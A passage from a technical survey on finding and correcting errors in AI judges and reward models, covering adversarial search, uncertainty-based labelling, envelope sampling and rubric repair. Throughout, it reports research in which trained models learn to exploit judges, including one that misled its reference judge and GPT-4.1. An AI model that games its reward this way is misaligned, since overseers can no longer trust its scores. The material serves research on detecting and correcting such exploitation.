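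Zhang and colleagues also sorted the changes that the two pools prompted in medical rubrics. The weaker model's answers prompted 56.5% of the penalties and prohibitions and 67.2% of the error corrections. This makes sense, since an answer has to contain a fault before anyone can write a rule against it. For example, a stronger model told to record only what someone said will probably not invent vital signs, so the expert who reads its notes will have no reason to think of a rule against inventing them.

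A stronger model's answers therefore suit a judge that gives too little credit to excellent work, or that cannot separate it from merely good work. They are less suitable for finding the faults that a particular base model will exploit, because the stronger model may not exploit the same ones. Fitting a reward model directly to these answers can also teach it superficial features of the stronger model's style.

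### Searching for outputs that fool the judge

Another approach is to search for the judge's errors directly. This means choosing outputs that the judge scores highly but that some independent evidence suggests are bad.

Bukharin and colleagues train a language model to do the searching. Its reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

Here R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is a second reward model, and T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. An answer that fails the condition gets a much lower reward. The search therefore looks for answers that R₁ scores as better than ordinary and R₂ scores as very bad. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the reward mainly favours a low score from R₂. With equal weights, a strict measure of success in the test setting fell from 93% to 16%, apparently because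 the search could then return good answers that the two models merely scored differently. Without the threshold T(x), the measure fell to zero.

The search found errors in all three strong reward models. Across about 50 pairs per model, human judges disagreed with the reward model's preference in 100% of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The rate for the overtrained models had been 18% to 24%. Each reward model gave high scores to a different kind of bad answer. Skywork's favoured answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model favoured long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest favoured answers without punctuation.

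The team then used the search to repair reward models. It added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one, and then repeated the process. After the second round, the search no longer succeeded, and language models could train against the repaired reward for two to three times as many steps before getting worse. The work took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for a standard run. No person labelled the 1,000 pairs. Skipping human labels would have been risky for the largest of the three reward models, because people confirmed the error in only 79% of cases. Sending a few dozen of these outputs to an expert would filter out the false alarms and still use most of the labels on real errors.

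It is less clear whether these are the errors that matter for training. The searching model is rewarded for outputs that R₂ scores low. Ordinary training has no such reward, so the search may find gibberish that no normal run would produce. But training stayed stable for longer, which suggests that at least some of these errors also arise in normal runs. More data didn't increase the benefit, and using well over 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the pairs being too similar.

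*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the main result with a combination of attacks. Language models trained against the hardened reward models beat those trained against the original one in comparisons judged by a language model. Stronger hardening gave no significant further gain and made the reward model slightly worse on ordinary data.

For judges that follow a checklist, *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained attacker with a prompted one. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion and still fail the task. If the answer gets full marks, a separate quality judge checks whether it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. This repeats for up to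 seven rounds. In one example, an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks under a rubric that required only the capital of France.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method. Much of the gain depended on writing answers intended to fool the rubric. Asking a model to think adversarially without writing answers gave 71.7%, and writing answers without trying to fool the rubric gave 72.8%. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

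This kind of attack looks well suited to finding the clinical judge's error, since a model that reads "Vital signs documented" might well invent some. But no expert takes part in the loop, so it won't catch a defect that the quality judge accepts. A team with an expert could keep the attacker but send the answers that get full marks to the expert instead of the quality judge.

All of these methods miss an error if the second signal shares it. If R₂ also rewards invented vital signs, nothing steers the search towards them. The methods also miss errors that the attacker cannot write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trained a generator to insert mistakes into solutions to maths problems, and by the middle of training it was writing steps that looked consistent but misread the problem. Real solvers kept applying theorems without checking their conditions, and the paper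 suggests that the generator struggled to produce mistakes of this type, possibly because the underlying model was too small.

### Asking about outputs the judge is unsure of

Active learning is a common way to save labels by labelling the outputs the current model is least certain about. One way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same task and see how much their scores differ. The team scores a pool of outputs with this *ensemble* and labels those whose scores differ most.

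Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a single reward model to compare two answers and estimate how far the pair is from the model's training data. If the pair is far enough, they send it to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but stronger judge. They distinguish this unfamiliarity from the uncertainty that arises when two answers are about equally good, which a better judge could do little to resolve.

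Sending the most uncertain pairs to the stronger judge worked better than sending random pairs. On RM-Bench, a test with 11,943 comparisons, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.9% when the most uncertain 44% of pairs went to the stronger judge, and to 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. The effect on training was smaller. When 18% of comparisons went to the stronger judge, the resulting model won 29.8% of its matches on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 28.5% under random routing and 28.1% without the stronger judge. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain samples to human annotators in the same way.

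Their results also show how many errors this method misses. The hardest part of RM-Bench pairs a correct answer in a plain style with a wrong one in an attractive style. The reward model was right on 44.9% of these pairs, which is worse than chance. Sending the uncertain pairs to the stronger judge raised accuracy to 65.3%, but using the stronger judge on every pair raised it to 78.9%. The stronger judge decided the uncertain pairs in both cases, so the 13.6-point gap comes from pairs on which the reward model was wrong and fairly confident.

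The errors that training exploits can easily be confident ones. Suppose five language models apply the clinical checklist. All five find vital signs in the note and give it full marks, so their disagreement is zero. A rule that labels the most disputed notes first would put this one last. Models from different companies, or with different instructions, might disagree more, but only if at least one of them checks the numbers against the transcript.

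Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between their two reward models predicted true quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary samples and −0.70 on samples from the adversarial search. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning on the unusual outputs the search produced, but almost uninformative on ordinary ones. The −0.70 is partly a result of the search selecting for disagreement.

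If the judge is just a language model with instructions, another difficulty is that nobody trained it to report its uncertainty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge weaker than the system it oversees must be able to flag the cases where it needs help, and describes language models as "spotty" at reporting their confidence.

Even with a perfect measure of uncertainty, we can only choose among the outputs in the pool. A pool of 200 ordinary samples will usually contain no example of an error that occurs once in a thousand outputs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more varied pool, with answers from 30 open-weight models to each prompt. An ensemble predicts the quality of each answer and how uncertain that prediction is. A rule then picks two answers to compare, and the ensemble learns from the result before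 the next batch.

In tests by Melikidze and colleagues, the best rules picked pairs of outputs that could plausibly differ most in quality, rather than simply the most uncertain pair. These rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. The labels came from a large language model, and the researchers measured success by average performance on benchmarks, which a rare error barely affects. The savings are therefore real for teaching a reward model what people generally prefer, but they are weak evidence that the same rules would find one overrated output in a thousand.

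### Matching the source to the error

A team rarely knows in advance which errors its judge makes, so it makes sense to split even a small labelling budget across several ways of choosing outputs. Eight ordinary outputs have a 90% chance of including an example of any given type that makes up a quarter of the model's writing, so labelling them covers the common errors. Screening is a good next step because it needs no training run. If screening finds nothing, the judge may still overrate something too rare for it to reach, and sampling from the judge-optimized model or running an adversarial search is then worth the extra effort.

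| Source | Choose it when | What it tends to miss | Cost besides labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The judge may misgrade common outputs | Rare overrated outputs | Almost none |
| Best-of-N screening | Bad outputs score clearly above good ones and are not much rarer than 1 in N | Rarer errors, ties, underrated outputs | N drafts and N judge scores per label |
| Judge-optimized model | Errors are too rare for screening and similarly overrated | Less overrated errors, typical outputs that the judge underrates | One training run |
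| Iterated RLHF | Experts are available between runs and errors surface one after another | Errors that first appear after the last round | One training run per round, with new labels each time |
| Stronger models | The judge can't tell excellent outputs from good ones | Faults that the stronger model doesn't share | Access to a stronger model |
| Adversarial search | A second signal would recognize the fault | Errors that both signals share or the attacker can't write | A prompted attacker, or about three times the computing of a standard run |
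| Uncertainty | The judge's doubts are informative and the pool is large and varied | Confident errors, errors shared by the whole ensemble | An ensemble or other uncertainty estimate |

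## Envelope sampling: derivation and procedure

Neither the base model nor π_j exposes every kind of judge error. Dandapanthula and colleagues derive a single query distribution that does better, the *envelope distribution* (ρ*). They start from an upper bound on the damage that a judge's remaining errors can do in training, and choose the distribution that minimizes one factor of that bound.

### What a wrong judge costs

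The measure of damage is the usual training objective with the true reward in it:

J(μ) = E_μ[h] − (1/β)·KL(μ‖π).

Training directly against the true reward would give the team π_h, the model that maximizes J. The *regret* of training against a corrected judge r is the shortfall J(π_h) − J(π_r). The substitution that gave the exponential tilt also shows that the regret equals (1/β)·KL(π_r‖π_h), so the regret is zero only when π_r and π_h are identical.

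Regret includes both lost true reward and the penalty for needlessly moving far from the base model. In the small model with ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and β = 10, training against the uncorrected judge has a regret of 1.60, of which 0.96 is lost true reward and 0.64 is the penalty.

The central theorem limits the regret for any corrected judge r and any query distribution ρ that can produce everything the base model can:

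regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r).

The last factor is the variance of the judge's remaining error on outputs drawn from ρ. It is a variance because an error shared by every output does no harm.

The *coverage factor* C is the largest ratio π_{r_t}(x)/ρ(x) over all outputs x and all t from 0 to 1. Here π_{r_t} is the model that training against the reward r_t = (1 − t)·r + t·h would give. This reward moves in a straight line from the corrected judge r at t = 0 to the true reward h at t = 1. If any of these models writes some output 1,000 times as often as ρ does, C is at least 1,000.

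In the small model, the uncorrected judge's error has a variance of 0.004 on base-model samples. But π_j produces each bad output 957 times as often as the base model, so C is 957 and the bound is 5 × 957 × 0.004, or about 19. If a query drew good and bad outputs equally often, C would be 2, the variance would be 1 and the bound would be 10. Both bounds are far above the actual regret of 1.60, so the theorem is loose here. It does explain why a tiny error on ordinary samples doesn't guarantee low regret, since the bound multiplies the error's variance by the coverage factor C, which can be large.

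### Why the bound holds

The proof uses a path r_t from r to h. Let Δ = h − r, and let A(t) = log Σ π(x)·e^(βr_t(x)) be the log-partition function, which is the logarithm of the constant that normalizes the tilt.

1. Differentiating A once gives β times the mean of Δ under π_{r_t}. Differentiating it twice gives β² times the variance of Δ under π_{r_t}.
2. Writing out KL(π_r‖π_h) for the two tilts gives A(1) − A(0) − A′(0), which is the gap at t = 1 between A and its tangent at t = 0. By Taylor's theorem this gap equals ∫₀¹ (1 − t)·A″(t) dt.
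3. No output is more than C times as probable under π_{r_t} as under ρ, so the variance of Δ under π_{r_t} is at most C times its variance under ρ. This is the change of measure.
4. The integral of 1 − t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which leaves KL(π_r‖π_h) ≤ (β²/2)·C·Var_ρ(Δ). Dividing by β gives the theorem.

Most of the looseness comes from the change of measure, because it treats every output as if it had the worst ratio.

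Bounds of this kind predate the envelope. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proved that the regret is at most β times the mean squared error of the reward under some model on the same path. The paper used this result to justify a scheme like two rounds of iterated RLHF. The scheme labels answers from the base model, then answers from an intermediate model, and fits the final reward to both batches.

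If the first batch brings the reward error below 1/β on every output, the intermediate model covers every model on the path to within a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so the team doesn't need an envelope. But the required size of the first batch depends on how well errors on common outputs predict errors on rare ones. If the team has to learn the score of each output separately, as in the small model, the first batch must contain the rare outputs, and the team is back to the original problem of sampling them.

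### Covering every model that training might produce

The coverage factor depends on the true reward, which the team doesn't know. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore choose a set F of rewards that they assume contains both h and r, and cover the models that would result from training against any reward in F. If F is convex, it contains the straight line between any two of its members, including the whole path from r to h. The worst-case coverage factor C(ρ) is the largest ratio π_f(x)/ρ(x) over all outputs x and all rewards f in F.

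For each output, let π̄(x) be the highest probability that any of these candidate models gives it. This function is the *envelope*. C(ρ) is the largest value of π̄(x)/ρ(x), and a maximum can't be smaller than an average, so

C(ρ) ≥ Σ ρ(x)·π̄(x)/ρ(x) = Σ π̄(x) = Z.

Every query distribution therefore has a worst-case coverage factor of at least Z. The normalized envelope ρ*(x) = π̄(x)/Z reaches this minimum, because its ratio π̄(x)/ρ*(x) is Z for every output. Any other distribution gives some output less probability than ρ*, so its ratio for that output is above Z.

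Suppose there are two candidate models over two outputs, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The pointwise maximum is (0.9, 0.8), which sums to 1.7, so ρ* is about (0.53, 0.47) and its worst ratio is 1.7. Averaging the two models instead gives (0.55, 0.45), which has a higher worst ratio of 0.8/0.45, or about 1.78.

The argument comes from data compression. Shtar'kov (1987), in *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages*, looked for a code that wastes little space on any message when the source's statistics are unknown. An ideal code for ρ gives message x a length of −log ρ(x), which exceeds the best candidate's length by log(π̄(x)/ρ(x)), the logarithm of the same ratio. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) calls the solution an "equalizer rule" because this excess length is equal for all messages. The smallest possible worst-case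 excess is log Z, and *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) shows that it is finite only if Z is. For texts of limited length, Z is finite but can be enormous.

### A ball of rewards around the judge

To get a formula, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both h and r are close to the current judge. Their set F contains every reward j + u whose correction u meets two conditions:

- its variance under π_j is at most M²;
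- its largest and smallest values differ by at most S.

The first condition restricts the correction to an L² ball, where M limits its typical size. The second restricts it further by using S to limit the gap between any two outputs' corrections.

The envelope requires the highest probability that any such reward could give to an output x. Write s = π_j(x). The most effective correction raises the score of x alone and leaves all the others equal, since by Jensen's inequality an uneven correction to the other outputs only increases their combined weight. Raising one output's score by d has a variance of s(1 − s)·d², so the largest permitted increase is

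σ(s) = min{M/√(s(1 − s)), S}.

Applying the tilt with this increase gives the closed form

π̄(x) = s / (s + (1 − s)·e^(−βσ(s))).

It is computed entirely from the probabilities of π_j, so the team doesn't need to know h. The judge's scores matter only through their effect on π_j.

The envelope is easier to read as a reweighting, π̄(x) = s·w(s), with weight w(s) = 1/(s + (1 − s)·e^(−βσ(s))). The weight is 1 for an output that π_j is certain to write, rises steadily as the output becomes rarer, and approaches e^(βS) for the rarest. Since √(s(1 − s)) is at most 1/2, the first term in σ(s) is at least 2M. If M is at least S/2, the clip therefore sets σ(s) to S for every output, and M has no effect.

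Take βS = 3, M ≥ S/2, and a judge-optimized model with three possible outputs.

| Probability under π_j | Weight w | Chance that the rejection sampler accepts it | Probability under ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 5.5% | 0.54 |
| 0.09 | 7.4 | 37% | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 16.9 | 84% | 0.09 |

The worst-case coverage factor of π_j is its largest weight, 16.9. Labelling envelope samples instead reduces the factor about ninefold, to the envelope sum Z = 1.83.

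The reweighting helps in both situations where samples from π_j fail. In the simulated judge with bonuses of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, suppose β = 1 and the base model writes each of the four bad outputs once in 400 samples. The least overrated output then makes up 0.13% of the samples from π_j, but 19% of the envelope samples with S = 9 and M ≥ S/2. In the concise-notes example, the judge-optimized model writes a concise note once in 2,450 attempts. If we treat "concise" and "padded" as the only two outputs and set S to 0.7, the size of the judge's error, half of the envelope samples are concise.

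The weight depends only on how rare an output is under π_j, so a harmless rare output is upweighted as much as an equally rare harmful one. In the small model, given enough optimization pressure, every kind of bad output makes up at least 1/(2(K + 1)) of the envelope's draws. The label-complexity theorem depends on this lower bound, and adding harmless rare outputs to the model would lower it.

### Two ways to draw envelope samples

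The first method is rejection sampling, which draws from π_j and discards some of the results.

1. Train the base model against the current judge to obtain π_j.
2. Draw an output x from π_j. Run the finished text back through the model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives log s.
3. Keep x with probability e^(−βS)·w(s). When the clip binds, this equals 1/(1 − s + s·e^(βS)).
4. Discard the other outputs, and continue until there are n to label.

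The model proposes x with probability s, and the sampler keeps it with probability proportional to w(s). The kept outputs therefore occur in proportion to s·w(s) = π̄(x), which is exactly the envelope distribution. The acceptance rate is e^(−βS)·Z. In the example with three outputs, this is 1.83/20.1, or about 9%, so each label takes about 11 drafts on average. The expert sees only the accepted draft, so rejection uses computing time but no labels.

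The number of proposals needed per accepted sample grows quickly with βS. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated that one simulation with five possible outputs, β = 2 and S = 7 would need 2.4 × 10⁵. With five outputs Z can't exceed 5, so the acceptance rate is at most 5·e^(−14). Raising S to 9 increases the number to 1.3 × 10⁷. Across a larger grid of 486 simulated settings, they allowed up to 200,000 proposals per setting and sought 512 accepted samples. They got all 512 in only 252 settings, and got none in 167. For the trivia experiment, the expected number of proposals ranged from about 10 to 1.3 × 10¹⁰, depending on β, but with only two answers per question the researchers could compute the envelope directly.

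The second method avoids rejection by training a model to produce envelope samples itself.

1. Train π_j as before and freeze a copy.
2. For any output x, define the bonus b(x) = (1/β)·log w(π_j(x)), using the frozen copy. The bonus lies between 0 and S and is larger for rarer outputs.
3. Train the base model against j + b. Equivalently, continue from π_j and train against b alone, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_j.
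4. Draw the outputs to label from the resulting model.

The tilt multiplies each probability by e^(βb(x)), which equals w(π_j(x)), so an exact tilt gives ρ*. With β = 1 and S = 3, the bonuses for the three outputs in the table are 0.10, 2.00 and 2.83.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this approach on the same 486 settings, with three random seeds each, where they could compare the result with the exact envelope. Natural-gradient updates, which account for how a change in the parameters alters the whole distribution, came within 0.01 of the envelope in total variation in every run. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. Adam, a common optimizer, did as well at β = 0.5, but at β = 6 it came that close in only 270 of 486 runs. When the gradient was estimated from batches of 256 samples, Adam came that close in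 81.

Language-model training is most like the last of these variants, because nobody can sum over all possible texts. The researchers used rejection in their clinical experiment, and they write that a scalable version of the method for neural language models "remains to be demonstrated".

### Setting β, M and S

The planned training run determines the optimization pressure β. Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest setting M to about the root-mean-square difference between h and j on samples from π_j. Estimating this requires labeled samples from π_j, so a team has to either guess M or label a few samples first.

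To choose S, the team draws a small pilot batch from π_j, computes each draft's probability, and adjusts S until the rule would accept a target share of the drafts. In the clinical experiment, they set β = 10 and M = 1. For each visit, they drew 16 pilot notes and picked S between 2 and 256 to reach an acceptance rate of 80%, then drew up to 32 new notes and labelled the first that the sampler accepted. The pilot notes needed no labels. A target of 50% means a larger S and a stronger shift towards rare outputs. It gave broadly similar but less stable results.

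The acceptance target also limits how far the envelope can differ from π_j. If the sampler keeps a fraction α of its proposals, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 1 − α. At 80% acceptance, this distance is at most 0.2, and in the clinical experiment the two sources selected the same note in 17 of 24 cases.

The gain in coverage is just as limited, because a sampler with a high acceptance rate changes the distribution only slightly. Since α = e^(−βS)·Z, the envelope's coverage factor is Z = α·e^(βS), while the factor for plain samples from π_j is at most e^(βS). At 80% acceptance, the envelope can therefore improve on π_j by a factor of at most 1/α = 1.25, compared with nine in the example with three outputs.

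### What the formula implies for long texts

The consequences below follow from the closed form, not from an experiment. The probability of a long text is a product of hundreds of token probabilities, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such sequence probabilities as "astronomically small". A clinical note of 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has s = e^(−90), or about 10⁻³⁹.

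With s this small, M drops out of the formula. The term M/√(s(1 − s)) becomes huge, so σ(s) equals S for any plausible M. The acceptance probability simplifies to

1/(1 + s·e^(βS)).

The sampler keeps nearly every text whose probability is well below e^(−βS) and discards most of those above it. The acceptance rate changes sharply near this threshold. With βS = 90, the sampler keeps the 300-token note half of the time. At the same average log-probability per token, it keeps a 310-token note 95% of the time and a 290-token note 5% of the time. Long drafts for the same visit probably differ in probability by far more than this, so an 80% acceptance target is nearly equivalent to discarding the most probable fifth of the drafts and keeping the rest.

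Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so the rule favours longer texts, whatever their quality. It also favours unusual wording and typing errors, but it has no particular tendency to select invented vital signs. A blood pressure of 120/80 is very predictable under the heading "Vital signs", so inventing it may lower a note's probability less than an accurate but unusual sentence would. If samples from this envelope contain many invented vital signs, that is probably mostly because training has already made π_j more likely to produce them.

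Long texts also weaken the envelope's protection against underrated typical outputs. In the concise-notes example, half of the envelope samples were concise because each kind of note counted as one output. If each kind instead consists of a million equally likely texts, then with the same βS of 14, concise notes make up only 0.09% of the envelope samples, compared with 0.04% of the samples from π_j. Raising βS to 30 would restore the even split, but the sampler would need about 5 million proposals for each note it accepts.

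A team can avoid this if it already knows which feature of the text matters, although identifying a likely feature is much of the problem. If the judge's error and its correction depend only on whether a note is concise or padded, the whole derivation applies to the two kinds of note instead of to individual texts. The team can then estimate each kind's share under π_j by counting, and label about the same number of each.

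### Where the argument can fail

The guarantee requires h and r to lie in the ball around the judge, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a team typically can't verify this. If the judge overrates the bad outputs by two points, as in the small model, a ball with S = 1 excludes the true reward and the bound no longer applies.

When scores have a fixed range, M and S can be set to include every possible true reward. In the clinical experiment, both the judge and the reviewer score from 0 to 1, so the corrections to any two notes differ by at most 2 and their variance is at most 1. Setting M = 1 and S ≥ 2 is therefore enough, but it makes the coverage factor too large for the bound to be useful. With β = 10, S = 2 and 80% acceptance, Z is 0.8·e^20, or about 3.9 × 10⁸. Regret can't exceed 2 on this scale, so the bound is informative only if the variance of the remaining error is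 below about 10⁻⁹. At S = 9, the coverage factor is about 10³⁹. Above 2, S is only a sampler setting and no longer describes how wrong the judge could be.

The derivation also assumes an exact tilt, which real training only approximates. For DPO, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the link to the tilt holds when the model has a separate parameter for every answer to every prompt, which no neural network has. DPO can also make the preferred answers less likely, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the lost probability sometimes goes to answers with the opposite meaning.

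The clinical experiment used DPO for at most 128 updates, on 32 comparisons between base-model notes. It recorded only which note in each pair scored higher, so a score gap of 0.5 counted the same as one of 0.02, unlike in the exact tilt. The real model's path may therefore include outputs that no tilt in F would favour, and the envelope is not designed to cover them.

An output that the base model can't produce has zero probability under every tilt and therefore under the envelope. The clinical experiment sampled from the model's full vocabulary, which gives every text some probability. In practice, the number of drafts limits which texts can be reached, because the rejection sampler can only keep what π_j proposes. A text with a probability of 10⁻¹² almost certainly won't appear among 32 drafts, however large its weight.

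Even if every assumption holds, minimizing an upper bound need not minimize the regret. The bound is a product, and the envelope minimizes only the coverage factor. The variance of the remaining error also depends on ρ and on what the judge learns from the labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues replace this variance with S², its largest possible value in the ball, and the envelope minimizes the resulting looser bound. For a particular judge, another source may do better. In the example with three outputs, if the judge is wrong only on the most common one, each sample from π_j has a 90% chance of finding the error, compared with 54% for each sample from the envelope.

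The direction of the remaining errors also matters. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved that if the corrected reward never exceeds the true one, the regret is at most β times the mean squared error under π_h alone, so the data no longer needs to cover the other models on the path. Their method fits a reward to the labels, then subtracts a larger allowance where the labels provide less information. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), methods without this pessimism need either data that covers all the candidate models or a coverage term that grows exponentially with the optimization pressure.

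In the small model, pessimism greatly reduces the regret that a judge's error causes. Scoring every bad output −3 instead of its true −1 is an error of two points, as large as the original judge's. But π_h almost never writes a bad output, so this error causes a regret of at most 0.000002, compared with 1.60 for an error of the same size in the other direction.

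## Labelling the samples and correcting the judge

After choosing its samples, a team has to label them and correct the judge. In practice, labels contain errors, and most corrections also change how the judge rates unlabelled outputs, which can make those ratings more or less accurate.

### Who supplies the true reward

If experts are too slow to label even a small batch, a team can get the labels from a stronger language model, as Dandapanthula and colleagues did, or from a record of what later happened to the output.

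*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used such records at Meta to correct judges of code changes written by AI agents. Some labels came from whether the code passed tests, and others from whether a change was eventually merged or abandoned. These labels are free, but abandonment doesn't always mean bad code. Reviewers' comments gave a reason for abandoning 57 of the changes, and only 27 of those were abandoned for a problem visible in the code. The rest were duplicates, superseded work or old changes that a cleanup program had closed.

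Experts can also miss faults when they lack the evidence. Two teams of engineers reviewed 36 code changes that had failed hidden tests, mixed with 20 that had passed. They saw the title, summary and code, and spent about five minutes on each change. One team marked only 3 of the 36 failing changes as incorrect, and the other marked only 4. Similarly, a physician who reads a note without the transcript can miss a wrong blood pressure of 120/80, because it looks plausible on its own. The reviewer should therefore see everything that bears on the true reward, even if the judge sees less.

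### What to record

A single score rarely explains what is wrong. In the clinical experiment, the reference reviewer returned several things for each note:

- a quality score from 0 to 1, with written anchors (0.25 for serious errors, 0.5 for substantial corrections, 0.75 for minor ones);
- a separate score for how much useful, supported information the note covers;
- counts of factual errors, unsupported claims and invented numerical vital signs;
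- a short reason that names the concrete faults.

The note with the invented vital signs received 0.5, but a note that left out half of the treatment plan might receive the same score, and the counts distinguish the two. Without exact definitions for the counts, two reviewers could report different rates of the same fault. For example, an unsupported "normal pulse" counted as an unsupported claim, not as an invented vital sign, because it contains no number.

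Written reasons also help whoever corrects the judge. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts labelled passages on which several language models disagreed, giving a reason for each label. A language model then used the labels and reasons to revise the coding instructions. The team should also record where each output came from and how likely that source was to produce it, since estimating how often a failure occurs may require both.

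### When the reference is wrong

A reference is most likely to fail on unusual outputs, which are also the ones that off-policy sampling gives it to label. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a reference can fail. The reference was a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, which labelled the data for training smaller judges and later scored the models trained against those judges.

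When the smaller judges gave a score directly, the judge's score rose and the reference's score eventually fell, as usual. Both scores rose when the judges reasoned before scoring, but the researchers read over 100 answers from one of the models trained with these judges and found that it had learned to mislead the reference as well. Its answers also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on a public benchmark, where they beat a much stronger model's answers about 90% of the time in creative writing. Adding a warning about such answers to the reference's instructions didn't help.

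The reasoning judges had learned from the reference's written reasoning, and without that training the reference's score fell again. A judge that copies its reference closely probably copies its errors too, so training can exploit the same errors in both. Correcting a judge can therefore make it about as reliable as the reference, but no more reliable. A team that uses a language model as its reference should have a person read some of the labelled outputs, especially those that both the judge and the reference score highly.

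An automatic filter for bad labels is a weak substitute. Shahidi and colleagues randomly flipped a quarter of the labels on 185 code changes, then gave each change and its label to a language model that could set aside labels it couldn't explain. The share of wrong labels fell from 25% to 20%, but the model kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes that had been mislabelled "merged". Its instructions favoured keeping good changes, so a stricter version might do better. However, training exploits the kind of bad output that looks good enough to pass both the reviewer and the filter.

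### Overwriting the labelled scores

Overwriting the judge's score with the expert's involves no interpretation, so a wrong label damages only one score.

It also generalizes least. Dandapanthula and colleagues varied how far a label generalized in the trivia experiment, where versions of the same question had the answers in a different order or the user's belief stated differently. Normally, a label on an answer corrected its score in every version. After 64 labels on envelope samples, the model trained at β = 4 was wrong 20.3% of the time, compared with 27.7% when a label corrected only the version the expert had seen.

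This correction is almost useless for long texts because it changes the score of only the exact text the expert reviewed. If the expert lowers the score of a note with invented vital signs, the same note with a heart rate of 74 instead of 72 still gets full marks.

Overwriting can also create an error where there was none. Suppose the judge scores every note 0.2 higher than the expert does, which is harmless. If the team overwrites the judge's scores for a few good notes with the expert's, those notes will score 0.2 below equally good notes that nobody labelled. At β = 10, training then makes the labelled notes about seven times less likely relative to the others. The team can avoid this by first putting both sets of scores on the same scale, for example by subtracting the average difference on ordinary outputs.

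### Rewriting the rubric

If the judge follows a checklist, the team can change the checklist in response to one label, and the new rule can correct the judge on every output it covers.

Good edits to a judge's instructions can make it much more accurate. Shahidi and colleagues had a language model study a judge's mistakes on 127 labelled code changes and then rewrite its instructions. On 85 new changes, the judge's agreement with the test results rose from 0.36 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge caught 64% of failing changes instead of 50%, and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones instead of 11%. Changing only the original judge's pass mark would have raised agreement to at most 0.42, even with the mark chosen using the test results.

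The main danger of a rule is that it applies to many notes at once. If the expert wrongly marks down a correct statement, an editor may turn that mistake into a rule that penalizes thousands of correct notes. With only eight labels, it is worth having a second reviewer check each disagreement that leads to a new rule.

Rules can also fail to carry over to a different kind of output. When Shahidi and colleagues corrected another judge using recent work by a code-writing agent, its agreement on 17 other recent changes rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 changes from an earlier version of the agent's workflow, it fell from 0.50 to −0.02. These samples are small, but the drop matters to anyone about to train a model, because training changes the outputs the judge will score.

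A judge can misapply even a well-written rule. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated scorers, reports that a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. During training against such a judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. This share did not grow with a strong judge, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric itself was at fault.

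*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such training made answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. One would expect this from a rubric that mostly rewards answers for what they include, and the paper suggests adding criteria that penalize specific faults.

A team can find out which problem it has by giving a stronger model the same rubric and the same bad output. If the stronger model also awards full marks, as it probably would for the line "Vital signs documented", the rubric needs to change. If it spots the violation, the team needs a better judge, and a longer rubric won't help.

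Models can still learn to exploit a judge after its agreement with the reference improves. Liu, Yu and colleagues had the reference write a rubric for each prompt and gave the rubrics to one of their smaller judges. The judge's agreement with the reference rose from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but models trained against it still learned to exploit it.

### Retraining a reward model

A reward model has no checklist to edit. It is a neural network that learns to score outputs from examples, usually from pairs in which someone has chosen the better output. The standard approach is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the labeller prefers output a to output b with probability

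1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Training adjusts r to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Each comparison slightly changes the network's weights, and with them the scores of all outputs that share features with the labelled pair. Nobody chooses these features, and they are hard to identify afterwards. One wrong label among thousands has little effect, but a consistent bias in the labels or the examples affects the scores of many outputs.

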